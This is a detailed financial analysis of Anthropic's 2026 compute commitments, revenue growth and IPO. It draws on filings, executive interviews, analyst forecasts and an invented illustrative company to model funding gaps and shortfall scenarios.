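Revenue at the third-quarter pace would fall slightly short of that, but October's pace was 19% higher. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic calculates the $81 billion by taking 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions and extending that pace over a full year. The figure isn't a forecast, and nobody outside the company has checked it. One busy month raises it by twelve times the extra sales.

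A surplus of $10 billion would not cover Anthropic's other costs, which were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.5 billion a year, leaving out donation charges and pay in shares. Adding them to the $70.7 billion gives about $89 billion, $8 billion more than the October revenue pace. The $70.7 billion also does not seem to include the cost of keeping the SpaceX capacity past the earliest date Anthropic can leave. If Anthropic keeps it, the shortfall could be well over $20 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its savings, but its revenue has been growing fast enough that it may not need to.

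Anthropic's revenue is small compared with all its future commitments. The $750 billion in The Wall Street Journal's report is 46 times Anthropic's first-half revenue, and the $900.9 billion total is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) put the quarter's operating loss and the commitments of close to $900 billion in the same sentence, which could easily lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that one caused the other.

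If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2045, however, it would take in about $1.56 trillion, about $660 billion more than it has committed to spend over the same 19 years.

That comparison understates Anthropic's costs, though, because it leaves out salaries, contracts Anthropic has yet to sign, and compute deals with no fixed price. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic estimated that those compute deals could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. That estimate is probably an update of the S-1's TPU estimate, and it would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

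The timing of Anthropic's contracted payments is a bigger problem than their total. The payments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, which is $36 billion more than its annual revenue at the October pace.

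## Why does Anthropic commit so far ahead of its revenue?

Anthropic has to order compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and its revenue has grown more than tenfold in that time. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, when it would have needed to order the chips to earn that money. To order the right amount, it would have had to predict a twelvefold increase.

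### The case for ordering early

Anthropic says in the S-1 that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to build and run its models. It competes for that compute with some of the world's richest technology companies, in a market it calls "intensely competitive", Forlini reported.

Anthropic has already ordered too little computing capacity at least once. In the first two months of 2026, its annualized sales more than doubled to $19 billion. Claude became less reliable because Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up, according to The Information. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company hadn't planned for growth that fast. By the third quarter, it was renting extra capacity at short notice for a much higher price. Nolan suggested that this expense may explain why Anthropic is locking in so much long-term capacity.

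Other AI companies are short of compute too. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* reported in September that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put chip supply at about 70% of demand. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that the company had to make "hard decisions" about which models to train and which products to expand, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. In this market, a company that orders late pays more and may not get the chips at all.

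Anthropic's shortage of compute was probably real, because the company is unlikely to have paid so much for short-term compute if it had chips to spare. The S-1 alone would be weaker evidence, since Anthropic wrote it to sell shares and excess demand is a flattering explanation for enormous bills. The shortage was also partly Anthropic's choice. Most of its compute went to research in the first half of 2026, so it could have served more customers by doing less research.

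### Amodei's warnings about buying too much

Before the shortage, Dario Amodei had warned about spending too much on computing. At the New York Times DealBook Summit on December 3, 2025, he said that AI companies faced a "real dilemma" because data centres can take years to set up and nobody knows how quickly AI will create economic value. He suggested that some companies were taking too much risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

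Amodei explained his reasoning in more detail in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on February 13, 2026. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could, since it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology, which he guessed would take one to three years. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, saying it might take a year or two, but he could imagine it taking five.

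He then gave an example. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at the start of 2026 its annualized revenue was about $10 billion. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order enough compute to match that revenue, at $1 trillion a year or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

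Even a fairly small forecasting error could leave revenue far below the annual computing bill. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the bill. If the second tenfold increase came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

Amodei said Anthropic had therefore bought enough compute for strong growth, but not enough for another full tenfold increase. He said things would have to go "pretty badly" before the company was in financial trouble, because businesses are steadier customers than consumers and its profit margins gave it some room for error. He also said some other companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He didn't name them, but The Decoder took him to mean OpenAI.

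The filings give mixed support for his claim about business customers. Judging by the retention figure Rijo reported, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 30. But few have promised to keep spending. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn. That was less than 2% of its combined purchase commitments and not-yet-started leases at that time. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

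### What each mistake costs

Suppose Larkspur, the invented translation company, expects $100 million of sales next year. Each dollar of compute supports two dollars of sales, roughly as at Anthropic, so Larkspur orders $50 million of compute on take-or-pay terms. Its other costs are fixed at $30 million. The table shows the results if demand is half or double the forecast.

| $ million | Forecast correct | Demand is half | Demand is double, customers turned away | Demand is double, extra compute bought late at 50% more |
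|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Sales | 100 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Compute | 50 | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit or loss | +20 | –30 | +20 | +45 |
| Result with a perfect forecast | +20 | –5 | +70 | +70 |
| Cost of the mistake | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Ordering too much compute costs Larkspur $25 million, while ordering too little costs it $50 million, or $25 million if it can buy the missing compute late. The loss per dollar of compute is the same whether Larkspur overbuys or turns customers away, since it wastes $1 on each dollar it doesn't need and misses $1 of profit on each dollar it should have ordered. Turning customers away costs more in total only because a doubling of demand is a bigger change in dollars than a halving. Some of those customers may also go to a competitor and stay there.

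But Larkspur makes a loss only if it orders too much, and it must find $30 million to cover that loss. It can correct a low order in 12 to 18 months, but if it orders too much on a five-year contract and demand stays at half the forecast, it loses $30 million a year for five years.

Growth makes overbuying much less dangerous. If demand doubles every year, Larkspur will need all its spare compute by the following year, so it pays for unused compute for only a year. Anthropic's case for ordering early therefore depends on continued growth, because the same contracts could bankrupt it if growth stops.

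An AI company can also use spare chips for research. Amodei described this to Patel with a simplified model in which a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half trains new models, and the company makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower than expected, more chips go to research, so the company gets better models but may lose money. If demand is higher, the company makes more profit but has less compute for research.

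Spare chips can be used for research, so they are never entirely wasted. But they are worth less than they cost because, according to Amodei, extra research spending brings smaller and smaller improvements.

His model doesn't quite fit what happened in the third quarter. Anthropic had underestimated demand, which in the model leads to higher profits and less research, but it made an operating loss, partly because it bought extra compute at a high price.

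### What had changed by autumn 2026

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By the end of October it was $81 billion, a ninefold increase in ten months. That was close to the growth Amodei had declined to bet on in February. In hindsight, Anthropic had ordered too little computing capacity, but that doesn't mean his caution was wrong, because he was trying to avoid a risk of bankruptcy.

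Anthropic's commitments grew about as fast as its revenue.

| Period | Annualized revenue | Purchase commitments and leases | Commitments divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $105 billion | 12 |
| Mid-2026 | $47 billion (May) | $587 billion (June 30) | 12 |
| Autumn 2026 | $81 billion (October) | $895 billion (November 2) | 11 |

The comparison is rough because the dates don't match exactly and the $895 billion may include some leases that have already started. Still, Anthropic was committing about as far ahead of its revenue in late 2025 as a year later, though the dollar amounts grew more than eightfold in between.

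Anthropic was already betting on growth when Amodei gave his warnings. In November 2025, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. The research group Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before revenue rose sharply, so they were also betting on future sales.

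Amodei hasn't abandoned the position he took in February, when he ruled out spending $1 trillion a year, about 100 times Anthropic's revenue at the time. Anthropic's average yearly computing bill for late 2027 to 2030 is about 1.4 times its annual revenue at the October pace.

Slowing growth has made the bet riskier in one way. Annualized revenue rose 72% between May and October, a pace that would almost quadruple it in a year. Commitments of 11 times revenue are harder to meet at that pace than when revenue is growing tenfold. Anthropic says in the S-1 that it expects its growth rate to decline over time. Mowshowitz, however, who put its commitments at roughly $800 billion before the amendment, thought it would need more compute than that.

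### OpenAI's $750 billion

Anthropic's largest rival, OpenAI, has also been planning to spend more. In July 2026, it raised its projection for compute spending by 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the same figure for Anthropic three months later, but the two companies were measuring different things.

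OpenAI's $750 billion is a forecast of what it will spend by 2030, so it presumably includes deals that OpenAI hasn't signed yet. *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (史, 2026) reported that most of the money is for cloud computing from other companies, although OpenAI has also begun developing its own data centres. Anthropic's $750 billion was the value of its signed contracts and the deals it was negotiating, and some of those contracts run well past 2030.

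Anthropic's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion, and it has contracted to pay about $452 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. That makes about $470 billion for 2026 through 2030, compared with OpenAI's $750 billion over the same years. The true difference is probably smaller, because Anthropic will sign more contracts before 2030.

OpenAI has other totals that are easy to confuse with the $750 billion. A company presentation from July projected about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan warned that this total might cover more than OpenAI's $600 billion compute target, and the same may be true of the $750 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of $1.4 trillion in October 2025, but it covered AI infrastructure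 in general from 2025 to 2033.

OpenAI plans to spend more than Anthropic with less revenue. It expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026, while Anthropic had $33.2 billion in the first nine months alone. OpenAI also expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in between 2026 and 2030. Its partners finance much of the construction, so its compute spending can rise faster than its cash use.

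OpenAI's plans put pressure on Anthropic to order early. The two companies compete for the same scarce chips and power, and if OpenAI has much more compute, it may build better models. Patel made this point to Amodei in February. Amodei agreed that buying more would bring some gain, but said a company that did so might go bankrupt first: "if you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves."

Copying a competitor's orders is also risky, because if Anthropic and OpenAI both order enough compute to win the same customers, at least one will have ordered too much.

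### Speeding up research, and slowing it down

Anthropic also wants compute because it hopes AI will do more of its research. Mowshowitz described its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI that then helps build the next version. According to his reading of the S-1, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

Anthropic may be close to the first stage. In the November 2 amendment, it added that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling dangerous AI capabilities. As Rijo explained, meeting that definition would trigger extra safety requirements.

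If AI systems do more of the research, the number of chips will limit how much research Anthropic can do, and the number of staff will matter less. Spare compute would then be more valuable than in Amodei's February model. Patel argued in the interview that a company with AI systems as good as top scientists could use them for AI research. Anthropic's plan in the S-1 is closer to Patel's argument than Amodei's answer was.

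Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Slowing development would be one way to reduce those risks, but Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It would accept embedded evaluators (presumably outside experts who test its models from inside the company) on its own, but would adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the rest of the industry did too.

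Anthropic's contracts give it a financial reason to take this position. Suppose it stopped all research on new models for a year. If that research would otherwise have used two thirds of its compute, about $47 billion of the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 would be for chips it no longer needed for research. It couldn't cancel most of that, so it would still be paying nearly $4 billion a month for those chips.

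While compute is scarce, however, Anthropic could use the same chips to serve more customers. In Amodei's model, moving compute from research to customers raises profits, so a short pause might make money at first. Later, competitors would release better models, and Anthropic's customers, many of whom can leave with little notice, would switch to them. Anthropic's revenue would then fall just as its largest bills arrived.

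If every major AI company paused together, customers would have less reason to switch, so the pause would cost Anthropic much less than pausing alone. A pause of several years could still be expensive, because Anthropic needs its revenue to grow to pay its bills for 2028 to 2030, and that growth probably depends in part on better models.

In the February interview, Amodei said that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with profits, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company. That is plausible, since few investors would want to hear that the company might leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

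## What revenue would cover the bills, and what if it falls short?

Anthropic has $70.7 billion of compute payments due in the year to September 2027. It would need about $122 billion of revenue that year to pay them while spending the same share of revenue on compute as in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue in that quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

### A simple model

The $122 billion comes from one division:

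required revenue = annual compute payments ÷ the share of revenue that compute may take

If Larkspur, the invented translation company, owes $10 million for compute next year and wants to spend no more than half of its revenue on compute, it needs $20 million of revenue.

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports this as a fall in "compute gross margin", the share of revenue left after compute, from 52% to 42%.

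Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year over four and a quarter years. If it spent 58% of its revenue on them, it would need revenue of $183 billion a year. The bills are heavier from October 2027 to the end of 2030, averaging $117 billion a year, and would require $202 billion a year in revenue. The November 2 amendment lists slightly lower commitments, $69.8 billion for the first year and $447.5 billion for the whole period, which would require annual revenue of about $120 billion and $182 billion.

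The result depends heavily on the share.

| Share of revenue spent on compute | Revenue needed, year to September 2027 ($ billion) | Revenue needed per year, October 2027 to December 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 177 | 293 |
| 48% (second quarter of 2026) | 147 | 244 |
| 58% (third quarter of 2026) | 122 | 202 |
| 70% | 101 | 167 |
| 80% | 88 | 147 |

The right row depends on how fast Anthropic's other costs grow. Anthropic made a small operating loss when compute took 58% of its revenue, so if its other costs grow as fast as its revenue, 58% is slightly too much. Keeping its costs in their present proportions would take $122 billion of revenue. But the other costs may grow more slowly. If Anthropic's other cash costs stayed at $18.5 billion a year, roughly $89 billion of revenue would cover everything due in the first year without dipping into its savings, with 79% of that revenue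 going to compute.

The model also applies a share based on expenses to a schedule of payments, though an expense and its payment can fall in different years. Revenue can come later than both. Anthropic warned in the amendment that it may record expenses for new capacity before that capacity generates any revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

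More importantly, the schedule covers only contracts Anthropic has already signed, and it probably counts SpaceX payments only up to the earliest exit date. Keeping SpaceX for the whole year would add roughly $15 billion in payments and $26 billion in required revenue. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute with no fixed price. If that spending falls in 2028 to 2031, as seems likely, it would add around $40 billion a year and raise the annual revenue required in that period from $202 billion to about $270 billion.

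About a quarter of the payments scheduled after September 2027 are conditional or can be terminated, so some may never come due. Without that quarter, Anthropic would need about $150 billion a year in revenue, but it would have less compute to earn it with.

### What forecasters expect

| Forecaster | Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, slowdown | Year to September 2027 | 81.7 | Extends the recent fall in growth | Publishes a newsletter |
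| Cape Fear Advisors, steady growth | Year to September 2027 | 193.6 | Repeats third-quarter growth | Publishes a newsletter |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 | 136 | Not public | Leads the share sale |
| Anthropic | 2028 | 190–200 | Not public | Sells the shares |
| New Street Research | 2030 | Over 500 | Analyst's estimate | Sells research to investors |
| Goldman Sachs | 2030 | About 685 | Adds business customers and everyone else | Leads the share sale |

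Cape Fear Advisors' two revenue paths are reproducible extrapolations that cover the same twelve months in which the $70.7 billion falls due. If revenue grows 47% every quarter, as it did in the third, the four quarters total $193.6 billion. The slowdown path assumes that quarterly growth keeps falling by about two thirds, as it did between the second quarter and the third, when it dropped from 144% to 47%. Growth would then be 15%, 5%, 2% and almost nothing, for a total of $81.7 billion.

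The slowdown path already looks too low. It implies about $19.5 billion of revenue for the last quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's October pace comes to about $20.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic would have to stop growing almost immediately for this path to be right. The steady path is even harder to believe. It ends with revenue of $79 billion in a single quarter, and Anthropic could hardly get enough chips to serve that many customers by next September.

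Anthropic needs to grow about 25% a quarter to reach $122 billion, or 11% a quarter to reach $89 billion. Either would be a sharp slowdown from 47%.

Goldman's forecast falls in this range. Its analysts expect about $685 billion of revenue in 2030, including $586 billion from business customers, according to *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). For earlier years, *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites a post on X saying that Goldman gave a prospective investor forecasts of $52 billion for 2026, $136 billion for 2027 and $442 billion for 2029. If revenue grows at an even rate through 2027, these forecasts imply about $109 billion for the year to September. That would cover the scheduled payments and Anthropic's other costs, though compute would take 65% of revenue.

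Goldman's analysts expect Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion on compute in 2030, which is 58% of its forecast revenue of $685 billion and the same share as in the third quarter of 2026. They also expect its free cash flow (the cash a business brings in, minus its capital expenditure) to be negative until 2030, even if revenue nearly doubles every year. Anthropic hasn't yet ordered most of the compute in the 2030 forecast, since its current contracts cost only $117 billion a year before 2031.

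Goldman has an obvious reason to be optimistic, because it is one of the banks leading the IPO and earns fees for selling shares. New Street Research is a better check, though it was also recommending the shares. *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the firm expected revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030. In its first report on the company, in late November, Oppenheimer also predicted a large jump in revenue (IT-Times, *Wachstumsschub für Anthropic*, 2026). The research firm New Constructs, however, called the listing the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and put Anthropic's value at as little as $144 billion.

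Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, which is less than the roughly $245 billion we get by assuming an even growth rate between Goldman's figures for 2027 and 2029. The $117 billion average bill would be around 60% of Anthropic's figure, so its signed contracts fit its forecast fairly well but leave little room for more spending. If the compute with no fixed price added $40 billion in 2028, the total compute bill would be about 80% of Anthropic's expected revenue.

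At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes. Even if that estimate is right, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be lower. Anthropic hasn't published the growth rate it assumed. Its commitments have grown more than eightfold since the summit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it still plans this way.

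### What could hold revenue down

Anthropic is bound to its suppliers for years, but most of its customers can leave when they like. In a passage Kahn quoted, the company told investors the consequence: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." The $10.8 billion of contracted revenue it had in June is about 9% of the $122 billion in the model.

The best reply is that customers have so far stayed and spent more. By September 30, more than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million, Rijo reported. Customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. That is strong evidence that they like the product, but almost every business was trying AI for the first time during this period, so it may not show how loyal they will be when they start looking for savings.

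Two customers provide a large share of Anthropic's revenue. According to Parekh, they accounted for around a fifth of it in the first half of the year, or about $3.3 billion. In 2025, two customers provided 12% each, or roughly $550 million apiece, as 程 (2026) calculated from a Reuters report in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. If they are the same two, their share of revenue has fallen slightly, but they now bring in far more money.

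Anthropic hasn't named these two customers. 程 reported that some investors guessed they were Cursor, a coding tool, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Both let programmers choose between Claude and rival models, so both companies could quickly take their business elsewhere if Claude became worse or more expensive. But if Copilot dropped Claude, some programmers would buy it directly from Anthropic, so Anthropic wouldn't lose all the revenue it gets from Copilot.

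Another guess is Meta and Microsoft, which would be a concern because both have told their staff to use Claude less. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* first reported this in October. Microsoft had planned to spend at least $1 billion a year on Claude for its own employees and has cut that by more than a third. 鲍's *Meta、微软设法减少员工对Claude依赖* reports that the number of people using Claude Code at Meta fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. Meta had laid off about a tenth of its 78,000 employees in the spring, but that can explain at most about a quarter of the drop. The main reason seems to be that Meta now has its own coding assistants, one of which has more than 30,000 users.

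The direct loss is small. Meta still spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in 28 days, or about $3,500 for each remaining user. That rate comes to about $1.4 billion a year. If Meta and Microsoft stopped buying Claude for their staff altogether, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion a year, or 2.5% of its October revenue pace. Staff use alone is also too small to support the guess about Anthropic's two largest customers. If those two customers paid equal amounts, each paid about $1.6 billion in the first half, while Microsoft's original budget was $500 million for six months. Microsoft could be one of the two only if it spent much more on Claude for its own products and customers.

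Both companies say that part of the business is still growing, and Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reports that Anthropic still leads in adoption by US businesses. Most customers can't switch to an in-house tool as Meta did, because they don't build AI models. But they can buy cheaper models, and a bill of $3,500 a month for each programmer is a good reason to look for them.

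Price competition is probably the most serious of these risks, because it could affect all of Anthropic's revenue at once. OpenAI and the makers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are competing hard on price. If Anthropic had charged 20% less in the third quarter without selling more, its revenue would have been $13.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion. Compute and other cash costs came to about $14.5 billion, so it would have lost about $0.9 billion in cash instead of bringing in about $2.5 billion.

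In *Chasing New Frontiers*, a report for the investment research company Morningstar, Khan (2026) argues against this worry. He argues that businesses will pay extra for the most capable models, as they have for the best software for more than twenty years, and that each new ability gives them another reason to spend. He also sees early signs that customers find it costly to switch. Morningstar gives Anthropic a "narrow moat", its middle rating for how well a company can hold off competitors.

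The comparison with software is only partly convincing. Companies keep old software because their data is in it and their staff know how to use it, whereas a programmer can often change models by choosing another name from a menu. Khan's argument therefore depends on Claude staying ahead of rival models. The third quarter was a mild test of that. Some users disliked Anthropic's new models, and growth slowed a good deal but didn't stop.

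In a price war, Anthropic could also keep cutting its prices for a long time before it lost money on each request. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, by Kahn's account, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic says it keeps getting more work out of the same compute. But at those lower prices it couldn't afford the research that keeps Claude ahead, and Khan's argument relies on that research.

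Revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules is a smaller concern, at 5% to 7% of the nine-month total. Anthropic improved its systems for catching them in August and September and expects their share to shrink, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Some will return under new accounts, so Anthropic won't lose all of that revenue, but the estimate covers only the violations it has found. Losing 7% of its October revenue pace would mean $5.7 billion less a year, though Anthropic could sell the freed capacity to other customers while compute is scarce.

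These risks would tend to occur together. A cheaper rival of similar quality would force Anthropic to cut prices and would also give its largest customers an alternative.

### How a shortfall would unfold

Anthropic would first **spend its savings**, which are large enough to last for years. Suppose revenue stays at the October pace of $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, other cash costs stay at $18.5 billion, and Anthropic signs no new contracts. Over those four and a quarter years, it would take in $344 billion and pay out $530 billion, a gap of $186 billion.

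The $131.9 billion Anthropic had on September 30 would not cover that. But the listing would raise $56 billion even at the bottom of the planned price range, and Anthropic arranged to sell another $26 billion in shares privately to Google, Nvidia and others. That would bring the total to about $214 billion before fees, enough to pay its bills through 2030 with a little left over, even if it stopped growing today. In 2031 the scheduled payments drop steeply.

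The margin is thin, though. If revenue averaged less than about $74 billion a year, only 8% below the October pace, the money would run out before the end of 2030. If revenue fell by 30% and stayed there, it would run out around the beginning of 2030. A company that bought no new compute for four years would also probably not keep its revenue steady while its rivals released better models.

Well before then, Anthropic would stop signing new contracts and end the ones it can leave. Cape Fear Advisors expects it to leave the SpaceX contract first. That would save about $37 billion a year at the full rate, but most of that spending would come on top of the schedule, so leaving would keep the gap from growing without doing much to close it. Eliminating the quarter of later payments that is conditional or terminable would help more, shrinking the $186 billion gap by more than half. Anthropic can't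 count on that, because it can cancel only some of those deals by choice.

Whether Anthropic could **resell or renegotiate** the rest would depend on why its revenue had fallen. If it was losing customers to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more compute, so somebody would want Anthropic's spare capacity, and Anthropic could sell it if its contracts allowed a transfer. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, there would be few buyers.

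Suppliers might still accept smaller payments rather than see Anthropic go bankrupt. If Google let Anthropic spread its $121.3 billion minimum over ten years instead of a little more than seven, the average bill would fall from about $16.5 billion to $12.1 billion a year. Contract changes like this are already common in the industry, mostly because of construction problems. Parekh reported that former bitcoin miners building data centres for Anthropic have renegotiated leases and pushed back delivery dates. One of them, Cipher, agreed to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns at a site in Texas, according to Parekh. At least 47 large US data centre projects have been delayed, withdrawn or blocked this year. In a slump, delays at the big cloud companies would give Anthropic some relief.

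**Borrowing or selling shares** is possible at any stage but gets harder at each later one. Anthropic has an unused credit line of $14.8 billion. If revenue were down 30% and savings were gone, that wouldn't cover four months of bills in a shortfall year after 2027. Broadcom's notes could cover up to $42 billion of chip rent, at 9% interest or more. Google's remaining money depends partly on revenue targets that Anthropic would be missing by then.

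Selling shares would raise more, but the price would depend on investor sentiment at the time. Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling 3.4% of the company at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the top of the planned price range, but it would have to sell 26% at New Constructs' lowest valuation of $144 billion. Anthropic therefore has good reason to sell shares long before it needs the money.

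## Did the gap spoil the stock market listing?

The gap did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares. On November 18, 2026, the company priced them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, in the largest stock market listing on record. It is harder to tell whether the gap lowered the price. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, while some of its backers had expected $2 trillion. By early December, the shares had risen enough to bring the company's value to $2 trillion.

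### "A yawning gap"

On October 19, The Business Times in Singapore published a column by Parmy Olson with a summary describing "a yawning gap between [Anthropic's] revenue and capex". The Wall Street Journal reported the $750 billion figure the next day, so the column can't have been a response to it. The largest published total at the time was Reuters' $518 billion.

Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic's IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud* that AI models were getting more expensive to build and cheaper to use, while AI companies' revenue growth was slowing. She thought power was shifting to Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which own the data centres and already have the customers. They can profit whether a business chooses Claude, an older version of ChatGPT or a cheap Chinese model. She added that this didn't necessarily mean a bubble was bursting.

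The summary gives no figure for the gap, and "capex" can't be meant literally, because Anthropic spends very little on its own buildings and equipment. The gap is large only when revenue is compared with all of Anthropic's future commitments. Business Standard's *Price for the future* (2026), an editorial published two weeks earlier, used the term just as loosely when it described the $518 billion as planned capital expenditure, although most of it was rent.

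Events that month only partly supported Olson's argument about the cloud companies. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, with about $18 billion of operating profit, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* (Parekh, 2026). But Amazon reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, and Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value over its spending.

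### What others expected

The $2 trillion valuation came from people who would gain from a high price. In August, Anthropic's bankers were mentioning it to potential investors, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*. Six of the company's backers gave the Financial Times the same figure or a higher one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*.

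Fortune (2026) calculated that a $2 trillion company would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion to be valued like the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. By the same method, a $1.5 trillion company would need $44 billion to $60 billion, which is most of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

This comparison is harsh on a company growing as fast as Anthropic, so its supporters preferred to compare its value with its revenue. A $2 trillion valuation was about 31 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in July, according to an analyst interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The software company Palantir was trading at 53 times its expected revenue for the year, according to a story on Euronext. But Palantir's compute bill is far smaller than Anthropic's, so it can keep more of each dollar of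 revenue as profit.

Patience (2026) argued in *Patience on AI* that open models limit what Anthropic can charge even if few customers switch to them. That limit would widen the gap, because most of Anthropic's bills are fixed. An analyst quoted in The Next Web called Anthropic's compute plans "highly uncertain". That was fair, but some of the uncertainty helps shareholders, because Anthropic can leave some of its contracts.

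Among the supporters, Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, was most impressed by how fast revenue per dollar of compute had risen. Six days later, Anthropic's amendment showed that this ratio had fallen in the third quarter. Seyfferth reported that New Street Research recommended the shares on November 17 with a price target of $105. At the other extreme, New Constructs' lowest estimate of Anthropic's value was about a tenth of the $1.5 trillion that investors were about to accept.

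### A record sale in a weak market

Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026). They did so even though the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 2.7% in a week and Jensen Huang had left his job as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. The orders probably overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order often ask for more than they want.

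Anthropic then increased the main offering by 19% to 980 million shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Its banks also used their right to buy another 147 million shares at the same price. Separately, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Press reports therefore give different totals for the money raised.

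| Total raised | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The main offering |
| $93.5 billion | The main offering and the banks' extra shares |
| $107.3 billion | The main offering and the private sale |
| $119.5 billion | All three |

The listing set a record with or without the extra shares. SpaceX set the previous record in June, when it raised $75 billion, or about $86 billion with its own extra shares.

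Anthropic received $117.6 billion of the $119.5 billion raised before fees, a split calculated from the closing announcement by Anthropic (2026). Existing shareholders, including the company's seven co-founders, received just under $2 billion. They sold about 24 million shares, roughly the number they had planned to sell before Anthropic enlarged the offering.

The $117.6 billion is 13% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, but 1.7 times the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. With the $131.9 billion it had on September 30, Anthropic has about $250 billion. That would pay the scheduled bills for about two and a half years with no revenue. Before the listing, its money would have lasted about a year and a half.

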